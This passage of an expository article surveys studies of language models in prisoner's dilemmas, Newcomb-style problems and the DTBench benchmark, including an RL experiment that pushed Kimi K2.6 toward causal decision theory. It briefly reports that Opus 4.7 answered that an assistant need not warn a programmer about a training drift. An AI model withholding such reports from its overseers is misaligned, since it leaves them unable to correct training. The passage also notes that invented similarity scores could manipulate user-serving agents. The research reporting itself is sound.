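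Cooperation also fell in a three-player game where each player could keep one point or contribute it to a pool that grew by half and was then shared equally. Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never contributed. Kundu and colleagues note that if each of the other two players follows a model's choice with probability one half, both do so only a quarter of the time. This doesn't make contributing less worthwhile, because every contribution returns half a point to each player. A model that switches from keeping to contributing loses half a point on its own contribution and expects to gain *b* points from the other two players (2*b* × half a point), so the threshold is still *b* = 0.5.

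### Similarity scores made of noise

A score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict the other player's choice. To check whether this affects models' choices, Kundu and colleagues told them which test had supposedly produced the score. Some tests covered moral dilemmas, personality or Newcomb-like problems, while two controls compared random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from these random sequences. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the sequences as noise. When the random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual. Kundu and colleagues compare this cooperation to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

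No theory that recommends cooperating with a copy recommends cooperating more when a similarity score based on coin tosses is high. Two players whose coin tosses agree are no more likely to make the same choice in a dilemma, so the score should not change an evidential player's estimate of how her choice bears on the other player's. It also gives a functional player no evidence that the two share a decision procedure. A model could reasonably cooperate because its opponent is probably a similar model, but it should then cooperate at low random scores too. A better explanation is that these models learned to connect a high similarity score with an argument for cooperating, and applied the argument regardless of where the score came from. Their expected-value calculations can be correct even though the score they start from doesn't measure how likely the players are to choose alike.

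Similarity scores from real tests also affected play in questionable ways. Models often gave different answers on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions. When the researchers used the rate of agreement as the similarity score, the models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points, barely more than mutual defection earns. When each model instead rated another's similarity after reading its answers and explanations, the ratings were much higher and the models averaged 1.62 points. But how often two models agree about chemistry need not match how similarly they reason about the dilemma, including about dominance.

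An opponent could exploit a model's trust in similarity scores. A model that cooperates because of a high score gets nothing against GPT 5.4 mini, while GPT 5.4 mini gets 3. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could invent scores to manipulate models that act on users' behalf. FairBot avoids this danger because it cooperates only if it can prove that its actual opponent will cooperate with it.

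### Shared reasoning, shared identity and habit

A model might cooperate with its copy because it expects the copy to choose as it does, or because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. Their cooperation with copies therefore came from inferring how the copy would choose, rather than from loyalty.

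Supporters of EDT and FDT would hope for this pattern, since a copy matters to a selfish player only because of how it chooses. But the pattern cannot show which of the two theories fits the models better, because they disagree only about correlations that do not come from a shared procedure. Za and colleagues also found that different model families reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. This is less surprising given that philosophers disagree about whether a rational player defects against her copy.

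Models can cooperate without any such inference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, many of them repeated. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a ten-round dilemma, where the last round resembles a one-shot game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, and the reasoning of models like it mentioned fairness and mutual benefit.

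Gemini's pattern fits a player who cooperates to encourage cooperation in later rounds. Claude's pattern may come from a preference for fairness or from a failure to think about the last round, and Affonso could not rule out the latter. None of these explanations requires a belief that the players' choices are correlated. The developer seems to matter more than the model's ability, since cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a model follows EDT or FDT, unless the rate changes when the correlation does.

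### What models say about decision theory

Researchers can also ask models which theory they accept. The main tool for this is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, which publishes scores on it, DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers, for example questions about what a given theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 test attitudes, for example by asking whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

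Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, so the best models have little room to improve on this test. Knowing what EDT recommends doesn't imply agreeing with it, since a causal decision theorist could answer every capability question correctly and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

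The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to take one box, as were models that did well on general tests. Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In a more recent comparison across developers, the correlation between capability on DTBench and rejecting causal answers was about 0.8 overall, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The trend does not prove that better reasoning leads to EDT, because newer models also train on newer text, and online discussions of decision theory often favour one-boxing.

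It is also unclear whether the trend is towards EDT or FDT, because the two theories agree on nearly all the questions. The benchmark includes few cases like the toxoplasmosis story, since defenders of EDT deny that it gives the unwelcome advice there. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report, suggests that the near-perfect trend reflects some other pattern of choice that the benchmark can't quite measure. It also notes that Opus 4.7, when asked, says it does not endorse EDT.

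A member of the DTBench team replied to the review with a breakdown of the model's departures from EDT. Excluding questions that also tested something else, Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of these, so those departures did not bring the model closer to FDT. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the case in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Given the tickle defence, both theories recommend smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of not smoking.

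Some of the excluded questions show that attitudes are hard to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the causal answer, but it could also reflect a view that the assistant has no duty to report such things.

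When asked which decision theory is correct, recent models favour FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it in 100 out of 100 answers. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, found that seven leading models took one box in Newcomb's problem, and that all six that answered the smoking lesion problem would smoke. This combination matches both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence.

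The same check includes a variation that reduces the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes, unless the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same two figures but still took one. The post describes Grok's answer as more principled, but no theory in the dispute supports choosing the option with the lower value. A model that always takes one box may have learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle rather than the rule that produces it.

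### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

The LessWrong post on Kimi links a model's actions to its statements. Its experiment used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that receive good grades. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against other instances of itself. None of the 32 prompts mentioned prisoners, cooperation or decision theory. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, two instances each write a haiku, and their scores depend on whether the poems mention a river. According to the prompts, the other player was an instance of the same model with the same prompt.

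For each prompt, the model produced a group of 16 answers. Each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15, and training reinforced each answer according to the difference between its grade and the group's average. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, for a grade of (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, for a grade of 24/15 = 1.6. The group averages 0.75, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely, even though the group would have earned more if everyone had cooperated.

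Defectors beat the group's average whenever the group is mixed, and as they become more common the average falls towards 0. If all 16 cooperate, every grade equals the average and training reinforces nothing. This is Neal's comparison within a single population. Comparing whole groups would instead favor cooperation with these payoffs, since groups with more cooperators earn more. The training therefore rewarded the model for doing well by the causal theorist's standard, which does not show that defection is rational.

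After 70 rounds of training, the effect extended beyond these games. In 1,000 answers to the question of which decision theory is correct, Kimi chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor. The trained model still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the change does not simply reflect a lost ability to work out what EDT recommends.

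The new attitude depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. The two answers after training are hard to reconcile, since many LessWrong users recommend cooperating. The trained model seems to have acquired a tendency to produce causal arguments, not a settled view, and mentioning LessWrong could override that tendency.

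The experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. It used one model and a simple environment designed to produce the effect cheaply. Developers are unlikely to train models on dilemmas that so closely resemble the twin case, and in more realistic settings the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier. Training for other attitudes might also easily reverse it. But developers may use far more training in which models interact, and nobody has a good estimate of the total effect.

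In some of the prompts, a lone defector received 10 points instead of 2, so the players do better if they sometimes choose differently. If both cooperate with probability *q*, each expects *q*² + 9*q*(1 − *q*) points, which is highest when *q* is 9/16. They then average about 2.5 points, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. A player using functional decision theory would therefore defect in nearly half of these games, so an individual defection is not a sign of causal reasoning.

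The post suggests that developers could protect a model by training it to choose the policy it would want every instance with the same prompt to follow. With the original payoffs, every instance would cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector earned 4, the best shared policy would be to cooperate with probability 0.75. A quarter of the answers would then be defections, and training would reinforce them until the model no longer followed the policy. The post suggests giving each instance a random number from an outside source, so that the model does not have to learn to randomise internally. Each instance could use its number as Hofstadter's players use their dice.
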